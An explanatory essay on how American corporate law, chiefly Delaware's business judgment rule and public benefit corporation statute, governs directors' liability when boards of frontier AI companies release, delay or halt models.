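# Directors' personal liability and board decisions to release, delay or halt frontier AI models

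## Who decides on a release, and who can hold directors to account

Directors' personal liability is the risk that members of a company's board must pay out of their own money for what they decided or failed to oversee. American judges developed most of the law on it in cases about takeovers, contaminated ice cream and faulty aircraft. This law now applies to companies that make frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

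Such a company can release a new model, delay it until some condition is met, such as more tests or a better safeguard, or halt it with no set end. Each choice can cause somebody large losses. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, warned investors that advanced AI "could pose catastrophic or existential risks to society" if developers handle it irresponsibly, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Those investors have also just bought shares in a company that makes its money by selling new models.

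### Directors, officers, shareholders and the charter

Shareholders generally elect a company's directors. The directors act together as a board, which hires and dismisses the chief executive, approves budgets and large transactions, and sets the company's general direction. Investors in startups usually want some of the board seats. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes these seats as one way for venture capital firms to reduce the risk of investing.

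Officers are the executives who run the company day to day, such as the chief executive and the chief financial officer. An officer can also be a director. Dario Amodei, for example, is Anthropic's chief executive and one of its directors. A suit against him could concern either role, and the protections for the two roles differ.

A company's charter (in Delaware, the "certificate of incorporation") is the founding document it files with its state. It sets out the classes of shares and their votes, and it can widen or narrow what directors may do. An unusual clause in OpenAI's charter requires directors to consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security questions, according to the California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025).

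Shareholders cannot order or forbid a release, because section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation statute puts the company's business under the board's direction unless the statute or the charter provides otherwise. A shareholder who objects to a release or a delay can sell their shares, vote against the directors at the next election, or sue.

### From safety tests to the boardroom

Suppose a company has just trained a new model. Its own specialists test whether the model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon, and whether the planned safeguards would prevent that. The company's own policy mostly determines who sees the results next and who decides whether to release the model.

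At OpenAI, evaluation results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of the company's internal safety leaders. The group may advise going ahead, or ask for more evaluation or stronger protections, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Management then approves or rejects the advice. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the April 2025 policy that governs this process, the board's Safety and Security Committee "provides oversight of these decisions" rather than making them. A model that reaches the policy's "High" capability level must have sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" must also have them during development, so the process can delay work long before release. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that this framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

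Anthropic's process is similar, but fewer people make the final decision. Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July, internal experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report, which colleagues check for weaknesses. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member who carries out the policy, then make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any plans for deployment or development that follow from it. The board learns of their decisions afterward, as does the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the outside body that elects most of Anthropic's directors.

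The one exception is that both the board and the trust must approve the Risk Report if a major reason for going ahead is the argument that the model adds little danger because rivals' models pose the same danger anyway. Directors' judgment probably matters most here, since the company would be conceding that the industry as a whole is imposing a high level of risk. But Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months and does not tie them to each launch, so even then directors vote on the report and its reasoning, which may cover several models.

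The board must also approve any change to Anthropic's policy. It receives quarterly updates on staff reports that the company has broken the policy, and prompt notice when such a report proves true and involves a material safety risk. Reuters reported that the board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October 2026 were Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drugmaker Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

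The board has general authority over these decisions. Directors can ask to see the test results, tell management to wait, or replace the chief executive. OpenAI's December 2023 guidelines explicitly allowed the board to hold back a model that management had judged safe, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says Board Can Overrule CEO on Safety of New AI Releases* (2023). However, neither company's written process calls for a vote of the full board on a routine release. Fan and Nguyen propose that corporate statutes require AI startups to have a board-level safety committee.

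The claim a shareholder can bring against directors depends on whether the board voted on the release. If it did, the shareholder can challenge the decision itself. If management released the model and the board never considered it, the shareholder has to argue that the directors failed to supervise, which is judged by a different test.

### Six companies and the law that governs them

The table is current as of early December 2026. In the last column, "management" means the chief executive and whichever officers the company's policy names.

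| Company | Legal form | State of incorporation | Listed on a stock exchange? | Who can stop a release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation under the control of a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation | Delaware | No | Management; the board; the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee |
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation | Delaware | Yes, since November 2026 | Management; the board; the Long-Term Benefit Trust where its approval is necessary |
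| Alphabet (Google) | Ordinary corporation | Delaware | Yes | Management; the board |
| Meta | Ordinary corporation | Delaware | Yes | Management; the board |
| Microsoft | Ordinary corporation | Washington | Yes | Management; the board |
| SpaceX (owner of xAI, which makes Grok) | Ordinary corporation | Texas | Yes, since June 2026 | Management; the board |

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against other interests, including a public benefit named in the charter. OpenAI had also planned to list its shares but has delayed this to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

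OpenAI's entry in the last column is somewhat uncertain. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit, which appoints every director of the operating company and can replace them at any time. This puts the nonprofit in a strong position on paper. But a coalition critical of the company's restructuring wrote in Not For Private Gain's *Sept 2026 update* (2026) that the committee "supposedly" has an effective right of approval that extends to halting a release.

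American courts apply the law of the state of incorporation to a company's internal affairs, which include the duties directors owe the company and its shareholders. The US Supreme Court reasoned in *Edgar v. MITE Corp.* (1982) that a company might face conflicting demands if several states could regulate the same internal matters. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that opened its share offering, lists a San Francisco address but Delaware as the state of incorporation. A California judge who heard a claim that Anthropic's directors had breached their duties would therefore apply Delaware law. Someone in Ohio whom a model has harmed has no part in Anthropic's internal affairs and may well be able to rely on Ohio law.

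Most of the largest American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where a shareholder needs only one share to bring an ordinary derivative suit, which is a suit on the company's behalf. SpaceX chose Texas, where the law would allow it to bar many shareholder lawsuits, according to lawyers and analysts in Reuters' *SpaceX would get enhanced protection from Texas laws, filing says* (2026). Since 2025, Texas has let listed companies refuse derivative suits from anyone who holds less than a set fraction of the shares, up to 3%. Before SpaceX listed, The Paypers' *OpenAI files confidential IPO registration with SEC* put its expected valuation at $1.75 trillion. At that valuation, 3% is more than $52 billion of stock, which very few investors could hold.

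SpaceX's bylaws, which rank below its charter, also make it harder for shareholders to sue directors. Shareholders must bring claims over directors' duties in the Texas Business Court and may not join together in a class action, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX's Novel Shareholder Dispute-Resolution Bylaws Could Have Far-Reaching Implications*. Claims that the court has no power to hear go to arbitration in Houston. The ban on class actions seems more likely to hold up in arbitration than in court, because a federal statute supports such bans only in arbitration.

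A company can also change its state of incorporation if its shareholders agree. Reisinger (2026) reports in *GC Cheat Sheet* that by mid-June 2026 shareholders had approved 11 of the 17 moves from Delaware to Texas put to a vote that season. A company therefore has some choice over which state's law governs its board's decisions about a model.

### Four kinds of suit

Suppose a company releases a model, criminals use it to shut down a hospital's computers, and patients die. The company pays large settlements and its share price falls. Four different plaintiffs might then sue, and any money they won would go to a different place in each case.

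In a *derivative suit*, a shareholder sues the directors on the company's behalf, claiming that their misconduct caused it to lose money. Any money recovered goes to the company, so the shareholder gains only through the value of their shares. If the directors pay $100 million, someone who owns a thousandth of the shares gains about $100,000. The shareholder's lawyers, who usually take their fee out of the recovery, often have more at stake than their client. The board normally decides whether the company sues, so in Delaware the shareholder must first ask the board to bring the claim or show that at least half the directors could not consider that request impartially.

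In a *direct suit*, a shareholder claims a personal loss. Someone who bought shares because the company had called its safeguards reliable, and who lost money when the truth came out, can sue over the misleading statement and keep what the court awards. Usually many buyers sue together as a class and divide the money. Under *Tooley v. Donaldson, Lufkin & Jenrette* (2004), Delaware judges distinguish direct claims from derivative ones by asking who suffered the harm and who would receive the recovery. If the share price falls because the company had to pay the hospital, the harm is the company's, so a claim over that fall is derivative.

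Anthropic's listing made both routes available to far more people. The company expected to sell up to a fifth of the shares in its offering to small investors, according to The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO as it breaks records* (2026). It also warned them that its public mission could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities in ways that reduce near-term shareholder value, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports. That warning would make it harder for a buyer to claim later that a delayed model was a surprise.

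*An injured person's suit.* The patients' families are outsiders to the company. They sue under ordinary personal injury law, and any compensation goes to them. They usually sue the company, which made the product and has more money than any director. To hold a director liable, they would generally need to show that the director personally took part in the wrong. OpenAI already faces suits alleging that ChatGPT played a role in shootings and suicides (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026, *OpenAI files for IPO*).

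A state attorney general or federal agency can also sue. Fines go to the public treasury, though a court may order payments to the people harmed. Often the government mainly wants an order that changes what the company does. Florida filed a complaint against OpenAI in 2026. Delaware's attorney general has an ongoing role at OpenAI. One condition of the company's 2025 restructuring was that the attorney general receive advance notice of significant governance changes, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

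If the board had halted the model instead, the hospital's computers would have kept running, no families would have had reason to sue, and a government would have had little reason to step in. A customer with a contract might complain, but that claim would be against the company. Only the shareholders would have a grievance against the directors, who they may say gave up large profits while a competitor took the market.

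So more kinds of plaintiff can sue over a release than over a halt, but directors do not necessarily have more to fear from releasing. Their risk also depends on how likely each suit is to succeed and who pays if it does. In an invented example, a suit over a release has a 2% chance of ending in a $500 million judgment against the directors, and a suit over a halt has a 1% chance of the same. The expected cost is $10 million for releasing and $5 million for halting. But if the company or its insurer would pay all of the judgment over the release and none of the judgment over the halt, a director who cared only about money would release. If somebody else would pay in both cases, the threat of a judgment would give that director almost no reason to prefer either.

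Directors have other concerns too. A lawsuit takes years and can damage a director's reputation even if the director wins, and a falling share price is unpleasant even when nobody sues. Legal experts told NPR that the demands of being a listed company may cloud safety decisions that could hurt Anthropic's share price, such as delaying a risky model. That pressure exists whatever the courts do. The law may add to it, push against it or leave it unchanged, depending on how likely a suit over a release or a halt is to succeed and whose money pays for it.

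## The duty of care: how courts review a decision to release or to wait

The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves and deliberate before they decide. Delaware judges start from the business judgment rule and rarely ask whether the decision was correct. The Delaware Supreme Court's *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985) describes the rule as a presumption that directors acted "on an informed basis, in good faith" and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. A shareholder who sues over a release or a delay has to overcome that presumption.

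### Four questions for the court

The business judgment rule applies only if the board made a decision. A vote to release a model counts, and so does a vote to leave management's launch plan alone. In *Aronson v. Lewis* (1984), the Delaware Supreme Court explained that the rule can protect a conscious decision not to act, but not a failure to act without any decision. If a director proposes postponing a launch, the board debates the test results, and six of nine directors vote no, the rule can protect that decision. If the results never reach the agenda and the model launches anyway, the rule does not apply, and the shareholder is left with an oversight claim, which is usually harder to prove.

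A board can also decide to leave launch decisions to management. Delaware's statute lets a board direct the business without running it, and a considered choice to delegate is a business judgment.

The court also asks whether the directors were disinterested. Directors have an interest if they stand on both sides of a transaction or expect a significant personal benefit that other shareholders will not share. If most of the board has such an interest, the presumption usually falls away and the directors must prove that their decision was entirely fair. A 1983 merger case divided fairness into fair dealing, which covers matters such as timing and disclosure, and fair price (Mitchell, 2023, *Proceduralism*). A model launch has no merger price, so a judge would probably ask whether its timing and terms served the company or enriched the directors. Directors can still win under this test. In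 *In re Trados* (2013), the court found that a sale approved by conflicted directors was fair even though the common shareholders received nothing, because their shares had been worth nothing beforehand.

Directors must also have been informed, meaning they considered the important information reasonably available to them. If they were grossly negligent in informing themselves, they again have to prove entire fairness, as the Delaware Supreme Court confirmed in 1993. Most large companies' charters now have exculpation clauses, which bar damages for this kind of breach.

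Directors' own money is most at risk when they act in bad faith. They do so if they knowingly break the law, pursue some purpose other than the company's good, or deliberately ignore a known duty. Courts can then award damages against them even if the company's charter has an exculpation clause. Potter Anderson's *The Omnipresent Specter of the Duty of Good Faith* gives this as one reason for shareholders' growing interest in bad-faith claims.

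If the shareholder cannot overcome the presumption on any of these grounds, the court leaves the decision alone unless it was irrational.

### The sale of Trans Union

*Van Gorkom* concerned the sale of Trans Union, a Chicago company that leased railcars and had more tax credits than it could use. In September 1980 its chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom, who was close to mandatory retirement, began to consider selling the company. He settled on $55 a share and had the controller work out whether a buyer could borrow most of that price and repay it from Trans Union's own cash within five years. This calculation showed what a buyer could afford, not what the company was worth. He then took the figure to Jay Pritzker, a takeover specialist he knew socially.

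Pritzker wanted an answer by Sunday, September 21. Van Gorkom called a board meeting for noon on Saturday without telling most of the directors why. An hour before the meeting, he told his senior managers about the deal, and nearly all of them opposed it. He spoke to the board for 20 minutes, and the directors had no written summary or valuation. The chief financial officer told them that $55 was at the beginning of the fair range, and nobody asked to see his study. Several directors later testified that a lawyer had warned them they might be sued if they refused. The board approved the sale after about two hours. Van Gorkom signed the agreement that evening at a party for the opening of the Lyric Opera's season, though neither he nor any other director had read it.

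The $55 price was about 45% above the market price of $38, and holders of 69.9% of the shares later voted for the deal. The trial judge ruled for the directors, but the Delaware Supreme Court reversed by three votes to two and found them grossly negligent. They had not learned how the $55 price was set or what the company was worth, and there was no emergency to justify deciding so fast. The high premium did not excuse them, because they believed that the market undervalued the shares. Their experience did not excuse them either, although four of the five outside directors were chief executives and the other had been dean of the University of Chicago's business school.

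The directors now owed shareholders any amount by which the company's fair value had exceeded $55 a share. The parties settled for about $23 million before a judge determined that amount. Robert Pritzker, Jay's brother, described the payments in *Roundtable Discussion* (Carney, Jacobs and colleagues, 2001). Insurance covered about $10 million. The rest would have been ruinous for the directors, one of whom had been in hospital throughout the sale and another of whom had died, leaving his widow to face the bill. The Pritzkers, who had bought the company, chose to cover the directors' share, which Robert put at about $1.35 million each. In return, each director was to give a tenth of that sum to charity, and Van Gorkom made three or four of these donations for his colleagues.

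Pritzker also disputed the court's facts. He said the short timetable was Van Gorkom's idea, and that he had been told a consultant's study put the value at $55. He was on the buyer's side, though, and was not present when Trans Union chose its price.

The case alarmed directors because the Trans Union board was honest, had no conflict of interest and had obtained a high price. A lawyer for the board called it "a wake-up call to corporate America", as Mitchell reports. Directors' insurance rates soared, and Delaware's legislature responded by allowing exculpation. According to Open Casebook's *Smith v. Van Gorkom (Del. 1985)*, this is the only case in which Delaware courts have held disinterested directors liable for damages for a lack of care, and a court would be unlikely to do so on the same facts today.

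### Gross negligence and reliance on experts

Ordinary negligence is a failure to take the care that a reasonable person would take, and gross negligence is much worse. Delaware's trial court for corporate cases, the Court of Chancery, has since defined gross negligence as reckless indifference to the shareholders or conduct beyond the bounds of reason, as in *Benihana of Tokyo v. Benihana* (2005). The trial judge in *Van Gorkom* had found that the directors were not reckless, so they would have a good argument that they were not grossly negligent under this later definition.

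A board that reads a safety report and misses a flaw in the tests may be negligent but is probably not grossly negligent. It comes much closer to gross negligence if it hears of a serious hazard and votes without asking what the hazard is.

Few directors can check a safety test themselves. Directors are "fully protected" under section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation statute (Delaware Code, *§ 141. Board of directors*) when they rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers, employees or board committees. They may also rely on outside experts if they reasonably believe the matter is within the expert's competence and if the company chose the expert with reasonable care. Directors need not make an independent inquiry into a report, according to *Experts and the Defense of Reliance in Delaware Corporate Law* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018).

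But the report has to concern the question the board is deciding, and directors cannot rely on it blindly. The chief financial officer's remarks did not help Trans Union's directors because his study concerned the financing of a buyout. Similarly, a report on how well a model writes software would not protect a board deciding whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. A report from an outside tester hired because it approves everything would not protect the board either, because directors must use reasonable care in choosing an expert.

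Skadden (2014) warned that even conscientious directors may have less protection than the phrase "fully protected" suggests, after the Court of Chancery read that phrase narrowly in *Rural Metro*.

### One test report, two decisions

In a hypothetical case, directors receive a 60-page report on a new model five days before a meeting. Testers have found that the model sometimes gives a beginner useful help with growing a dangerous virus. They estimate a 3% to 20% chance that a determined user could get past the safeguards, and think three more months of work might narrow that range. A rival will launch in six weeks. The finance team estimates that waiting would cost $400 million.

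In both versions, the directors read the same report and question the head of testing, an outside biologist and the chief financial officer for two hours. They ask why the range is so wide, whether the company could withdraw the model if misuse appeared, and what a delay would achieve. In one version they then vote seven to two to release the model with closer monitoring, and in the other they vote seven to two to wait three months. No director has a personal stake in either result.

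Suppose the release ends in a disaster that costs the company $2 billion, or the delay lets the rival take a third of the company's customers. If shareholders sued in either case, a Delaware court would very likely dismiss the suit. Judges look at the information directors had on the day of the vote, so neither outcome counts against the board. *Director Liability* (Williams, Koch and Lyons, 2012) concludes that disinterested directors can still make good-faith decisions without fear that a court will hold them liable in hindsight. Trans Union's board also took two hours, but its members had no notice or documents and got hardly any answers.

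A change in process could remove the protection from either decision:

| What goes wrong | The release | The delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Directors are uninformed | The chief executive summarizes the report aloud and nobody asks to see it | The chief executive asks for three months and nobody asks what waiting would cost or achieve |
| Most directors have a personal interest | They will receive large bonuses if the model launches this quarter | They own large stakes in the rival that will launch first |
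| Directors act in bad faith | They know that the release is illegal and vote for it anyway | They want the share price to fall so that they can buy shares cheaply |
| There is no decision | The report never reaches the agenda and the model launches on schedule | Management shelves the model and the board never discusses it |

A board can sometimes repair an uninformed decision, and a careless delay is easier to repair than a careless release. In *Van Gorkom* the court considered separately whether the directors' later conduct had cured their first mistake. It found that it had not, partly because the directors approved changes to the agreement without seeing those either. Directors who ordered a delay without asking its cost could get the figures a week later and vote again. After an uninformed release, they could withdraw a model that runs on the company's own servers, but they could not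 undo harm already done or recall a model that people had downloaded.

### Is the rule neutral between speed and caution?

Courts apply the same legal test to a release and a delay. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the lawyer's reported warning of a lawsuit gave Trans Union's directors no valid reason to approve a deal they did not understand, since an informed board that refused an offer would face "no ultimate liability". Directors who hear that shareholders will sue if they postpone a launch could rely on the same reasoning, although suits over a halt raise some further problems.

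Competition does not automatically excuse haste. The court pointed to a 1974 case in which a judge blocked the $480 million sale of an oil and gas business. The seller's experienced board had approved the sale in a couple of hours, on a day and a half's notice, when the company needed cash and an energy crisis was affecting the value of the assets. A rival's launch date may justify a short meeting, but the board would probably still need to see the test results.

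Still, good process takes time, which slightly favors caution. In *Delaware Law and Entrepreneurial Corporate Governance*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the law professor Martin Edwards argues that Delaware judges have become uncomfortable with founders who act quickly and keep few records of deliberation. His examples include a ruling against Elon Musk's pay package at Tesla and another on a plan to move companies to Nevada. But these cases concerned executives' pay and power, where judges are most suspicious, and the Delaware Supreme Court has since reversed both rulings. For a product launch by a disinterested board, the extra process might take a few days but would not require a three-month delay.

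Companies' own procedures favor release more strongly. Management at OpenAI and Anthropic can launch most models without a full board vote, so directors have to act to stop a launch. If they fail to consider the matter, the model will tend to be released.

### Shares, options and personal interest

Stock-based pay can also push directors toward release, usually without making them "interested" in the legal sense. A director who owns shares gains and loses with every other shareholder, and Delaware courts generally see this as a reason to trust the director's judgment. Stock options, by contrast, pay when the price rises but cost the holder nothing when it falls.

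Suppose a company's shares trade at $100 and will stay there if it delays a model. Releasing the model has an 80% chance of raising the price to $120 and a 20% chance of causing a disaster that makes the shares worthless. The shares would be worth an average of $96 after a release, so someone who owned only shares would do better to wait. But a director with 100,000 options to buy at $100 would gain $2 million if the release went well and nothing if it didn't, for an average gain of $1.6 million, compared with nothing from waiting.

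A shareholder could argue that a director's stock options are a personal interest. The argument would probably fail unless the award was very large for that director or depended on the launch itself. Under Delaware law, a director's stock in a public benefit corporation, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, does not by itself create a conflict when the director balances profit against other interests.

A 2025 amendment may help directors further. If a listed company's board has found a director independent under stock exchange rules, courts must presume that the director is disinterested in transactions to which the director is not a party. Haynes Boone's *Delaware's Corporate Law Reform* says it is unclear how far the 2025 amendments override earlier cases.

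### Does the rule protect AI decisions too well?

Some scholars think courts defer too much to boards. Montagnani and Passador (2026), in *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0 in the EU AI Act*, argue that courts defer to directors because directors make the decisions themselves. If directors depend on AI systems that they neither understand nor seriously question, the business judgment rule may protect "abdication". More paperwork may not help, since a company can document its oversight thoroughly without anyone exercising judgment. Montagnani and Passador want directors to understand the technology well enough to challenge its output.

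Their article is about companies that use AI. There is little research on the directors of companies that develop it, and *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also leaves developers out. But the concern applies to a developer's board too. Directors who cannot follow a safety report may still spend an hour asking polite questions before they vote, and the minutes would make their review look careful to a court.

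Mitchell argues that since the 1980s Delaware courts have rewarded directors for following set procedures, whatever the result for shareholders, and that the courts should reconsider this approach. In the example above, a board could follow every step and still release a model that most experts would have held back.

The usual reply is that judges would do worse than directors. They lack technical training, and they see the case after the disaster, when the danger looks obvious. In *Joy v. North* (1982), a federal appeals court called after-the-fact litigation a very imperfect way to evaluate business decisions. It added that shareholders can spread their money over many companies, so they may prefer boards that take risks.

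The point about technical training is only partly convincing, because courts already decide, with help from expert witnesses, whether aircraft and medicines were dangerously defective. Hindsight is a stronger reason for judicial restraint, particularly when testers could say only that a risk was between 3% and 20%. The argument about spreading risk works for shareholders, but not for someone who never chose to invest and is injured by a released model. The duty of care was designed to protect the company and its shareholders, so that person's injury matters in a shareholder's suit mainly through the losses it causes the company.

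## Whose interests a board may weigh

Directors of an ordinary Delaware company may protect the public when doing so plausibly serves the company's long-term value. In *Revlon* (1986), a fight over the sale of a cosmetics company, the Delaware Supreme Court let directors consider groups other than stockholders "provided there are rationally related benefits accruing to the stockholders". These groups can include creditors, customers, employees and perhaps the wider community. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, Laster (2024) explained that helping creditors, for example, might make it easier for a company to borrow later.

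A board that delays a frontier model can usually link the delay to the company's interests. If the model helped someone commit mass murder, the company could face lawsuits and new regulation, and its customers and researchers might leave. The business judgment rule protects directors who are informed and disinterested and honestly believe that waiting is good for the company. They do not have to prove that the delay will save more money than it costs.

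The main exception is a sale of the company for cash. Shareholders will have no stake in the business afterward, so the directors must seek the best price. Revlon's directors broke this rule by favoring a bidder partly because it had promised to support the price of notes Revlon had issued. By the same reasoning, directors selling an ordinary AI company for cash could not choose a lower bid for the bidder's better safety record.

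### Craigslist and the meaning of "Inc."

Directors may also face legal trouble if they openly put another goal ahead of the company's value, as the two men who controlled craigslist did in *eBay v. Newmark* (2010). Craigslist, the classified-ads website, was an ordinary for-profit company. The auction company eBay bought 28.4% of it in 2004 and later began competing with it. In January 2008 Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster, who were directors and owned the remaining shares, took three steps against eBay. They staggered the board's elections, so that shareholders could no longer replace all the directors at once. They adopted a rights plan, or "poison pill", which would have made it very costly for eBay to buy more shares. They also issued new shares on terms that eBay declined, which cut its stake to 24.9%. According to the Delaware court's opinion, a shareholder needed at least 25% to be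 sure of electing one of the three directors.

Newmark and Buckmaster said that the rights plan protected craigslist's culture. According to Voss's *The eBay Decision* (2010), the court had to decide whether that could justify the plan without any effort to promote shareholder value. The judge, Chancellor William Chandler, upheld the staggered elections but canceled the rights plan and the share issue, according to Potter Anderson's *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*. Chandler wrote that directors who choose the for-profit form must promote the company's value for its stockholders: "The 'Inc.' after the company name has to mean at least that." *The Corporate Objective after eBay v. Newmark* (2017) reports that many commentators took this as proof that a for-profit company may have no final goal other than stockholder value.

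The case is a weaker precedent for a decision about a model. Chandler reviewed the rights plan under a stricter test than the business judgment rule, because directors can use such plans to stay in power. Directors who halt a model are not usually suspected of doing so for that reason.

The directors' reasons would still matter. If the minutes record that the board is halting a model because a disaster could ruin the company, a shareholder has almost no claim. But the shareholder can quote Chandler if the minutes record that the halt will never benefit shareholders and that the board does not care. A careful lawyer can make sure the minutes give the first reason, but the directors would also have to believe it, since they might have to testify.

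### A Meta shareholder's wider argument

James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, tried to make directors count more of the harm that a company does to others. He argued that most investors own shares in many companies, so if Meta raised its profits by damaging the wider economy, they could lose more on their other holdings than they gained on Meta. Institutions, many of which must diversify by law, held 75% of Meta's publicly traded shares. McRitchie cited news reports that Meta had put engagement ahead of users' safety, including teenagers' mental health.

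He also argued that Meta's directors had a conflict of interest because so much of their wealth was in Meta. Mark Zuckerberg's shares alone were worth about $67.6 billion. Under this theory, the directors would have had to prove that their decisions did not harm the economy as a whole.

Laster dismissed the suit. He held that directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that one company, whatever else those shareholders own. *Revlon* strongly supported his view. Revlon had recently exchanged notes for some of its shareholders' stock, so many of the noteholders its directors tried to protect probably still owned shares. Even so, the directors could not consider those people's interests as noteholders. Laster reasoned that they could not have considered shareholders' interests as employees, customers or diversified investors either.

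For an ordinary company with a frontier model, harm to others matters under the directors' duty only to the extent that it also harms the company. If a model brought down the banking system, a shareholder might lose their job, their pension and most of their savings, but only the fall in the AI company's value would count.

The usual justification is that other laws deal with harm to outsiders. As Lipton (2025) describes the theory in *The Legitimation of Shareholder Primacy*, fines, wary customers and departing employees make such harm expensive, so a company that pursues profit will mostly avoid it. Delaware is also badly placed to regulate. It has about 0.3% of the American population, and as Laster pointed out, founders who disliked its answer could incorporate elsewhere.

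### When the harm is larger than the company

This theory fails if a company can do more harm than it can pay for. Because of limited liability, shareholders can lose only the value of their shares, even if the company owes ten times what it owns.

A hypothetical company is worth $1 trillion. Releasing a model would earn shareholders $30 billion more than holding it back, but would carry a 1% chance of a disaster that does $10 trillion of harm.

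| | Shareholders | Society as a whole |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gain from release | $30 billion | $30 billion |
| Loss in a disaster | $1 trillion | $10 trillion |
| Expected loss, at a 1% chance | $10 billion | $100 billion |
| Result on balance | Gain of $20 billion | Loss of $70 billion |
| Chance of disaster above which release does not pay | 3% | 0.3% |

The calculation assumes that the company has no insurance, that courts make it pay for all the harm until its money runs out, and that its whole value can go to the victims. It also assumes that shareholders keep the $30 billion even if the disaster happens, and that they care only about their average return from this company. Society's column leaves out whatever the model is worth to its users beyond the company's profit. If that value exceeded $70 billion, release would be worthwhile for society too.

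Some of these assumptions make the gap look smaller than it would be. Victims often cannot prove who harmed them, and the company's value would probably collapse before they could collect damages. Shareholders in a smaller company have even less to lose. If this company were worth $100 billion, its shareholders would expect to gain from release as long as the chance of disaster was below 30%.

McRitchie's theory would have closed part of the gap. Suppose that $4 trillion of the unpaid harm fell on other listed companies. For investors who owned the same fraction of every company, release would bring an expected loss of $40 billion on their other shares, which would turn their $20 billion gain into a $20 billion loss. But even under this theory, harm to people who own no shares would not have counted.

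Directors in the example would not have to release the model. Laster distinguishes between directors' legal duty and the test a court applies when somebody sues. Their duty is to promote the company's value, which on these figures favors release. But a court would apply the business judgment rule and would very likely uphold either choice. Nobody can measure a 1% risk precisely, and a board that feared the true figure was 4% could decide to wait even if it considered only the shareholders' interests.

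### What a public benefit corporation changes

Directors of OpenAI and Anthropic can weigh harm to outsiders for its own sake, because both companies are public benefit corporations. Section 362 of Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires such a company's charter to name at least one specific public benefit, which can be a reduction in some harm. Section 365(a) requires directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the named benefit.

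In the example above, directors could weigh the full $100 billion of expected harm. They could hold the model back without a business reason, even if they were certain that this would cost shareholders money.

The statute does not specify how much weight each interest should get. Under section 365(b), directors meet their duties if their decision is informed and disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A board that released the model because it expected large medical benefits would probably pass this test as easily as a board that waited.

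In July 2026, the Court of Chancery ruled for the first time on the duties of a public benefit corporation's directors in a sale of control. MPower Financing, one such corporation, was short of cash and had accepted money from two existing lenders on terms that let them raise their stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other shareholders sued the directors who had approved the deal. They relied on *Revlon*, which normally requires directors to seek the highest price when control of a company changes hands. Greco and Guarnera (2026), in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, report that the court refused to apply *Revlon* because directors cannot pursue only the highest price and also balance three sets of interests. The court dismissed the case under section 365(b), partly because the shareholders had challenged the search for better offers but not the balancing.

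Unlike Revlon's directors, a public benefit corporation's directors could probably sell to the bidder with the better safety record at a somewhat lower price. The court left open whether it might review such sales more strictly in another case. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, by Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, reports that the court also read the "sound judgment" test as a ban on corporate waste, which roughly means giving away the company's assets for nothing worthwhile. Very few decisions about a model would fail that test.

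People outside the company cannot enforce the balancing duty. Under Section 365(b), directors owe no duty to someone merely because that person benefits from the company's public purpose or is affected by its conduct. If a model made a deadly attack possible, a victim's family could not sue the directors for giving public safety too little weight.

Shareholders can sue under section 367 only if they together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million, whichever is less. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, so a few investors there could pool their holdings and bring a case. OpenAI is not yet listed, so its shareholders would need the full 2%. The OpenAI Foundation's stake of about 26% was worth close to $200 billion in September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain, which implies that 2% was worth about $15 billion. OpenAI's planned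 listing would cut the requirement to $2 million.

The same threshold applies to shareholders who think a board has been too careful. It gives some protection to both hasty and cautious boards, though investors more often have a financial reason to complain about caution.

Even a successful suit might cost the directors nothing. Under section 365(c), a failure to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty unless the director has a conflict of interest or the charter says otherwise. A normal exculpation clause would then bar damages. The statute gives good legal protection to directors who want to be careful, but puts very little pressure on other directors to be careful.

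### OpenAI's mission-only clause

A charter can change directors' duties further, and Laster suggested that even an ordinary company's charter may do so. If the charter says that the company exists only to run a river ferry, for example, its directors cannot close the ferry and build a toll bridge, however profitable the bridge would be. His remarks were not necessary to decide the cases before him, so they do not bind other judges. J. S. Liptrap argues in *Delaware Chancery Weighs In on Maximizing Shareholder Value*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, that Laster is probably right, but the law professor Stephen Bainbridge doubts that a company can use its charter to opt out of maximizing shareholders' wealth.

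OpenAI's charter contains such a change. In December 2024 the company proposed ending the nonprofit's control over its business. Under that plan, directors would at best have had to balance OpenAI's mission against shareholders' interests, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities, objected to parts of the plan. In October 2025 they let a revised version go ahead in return for a list of commitments.

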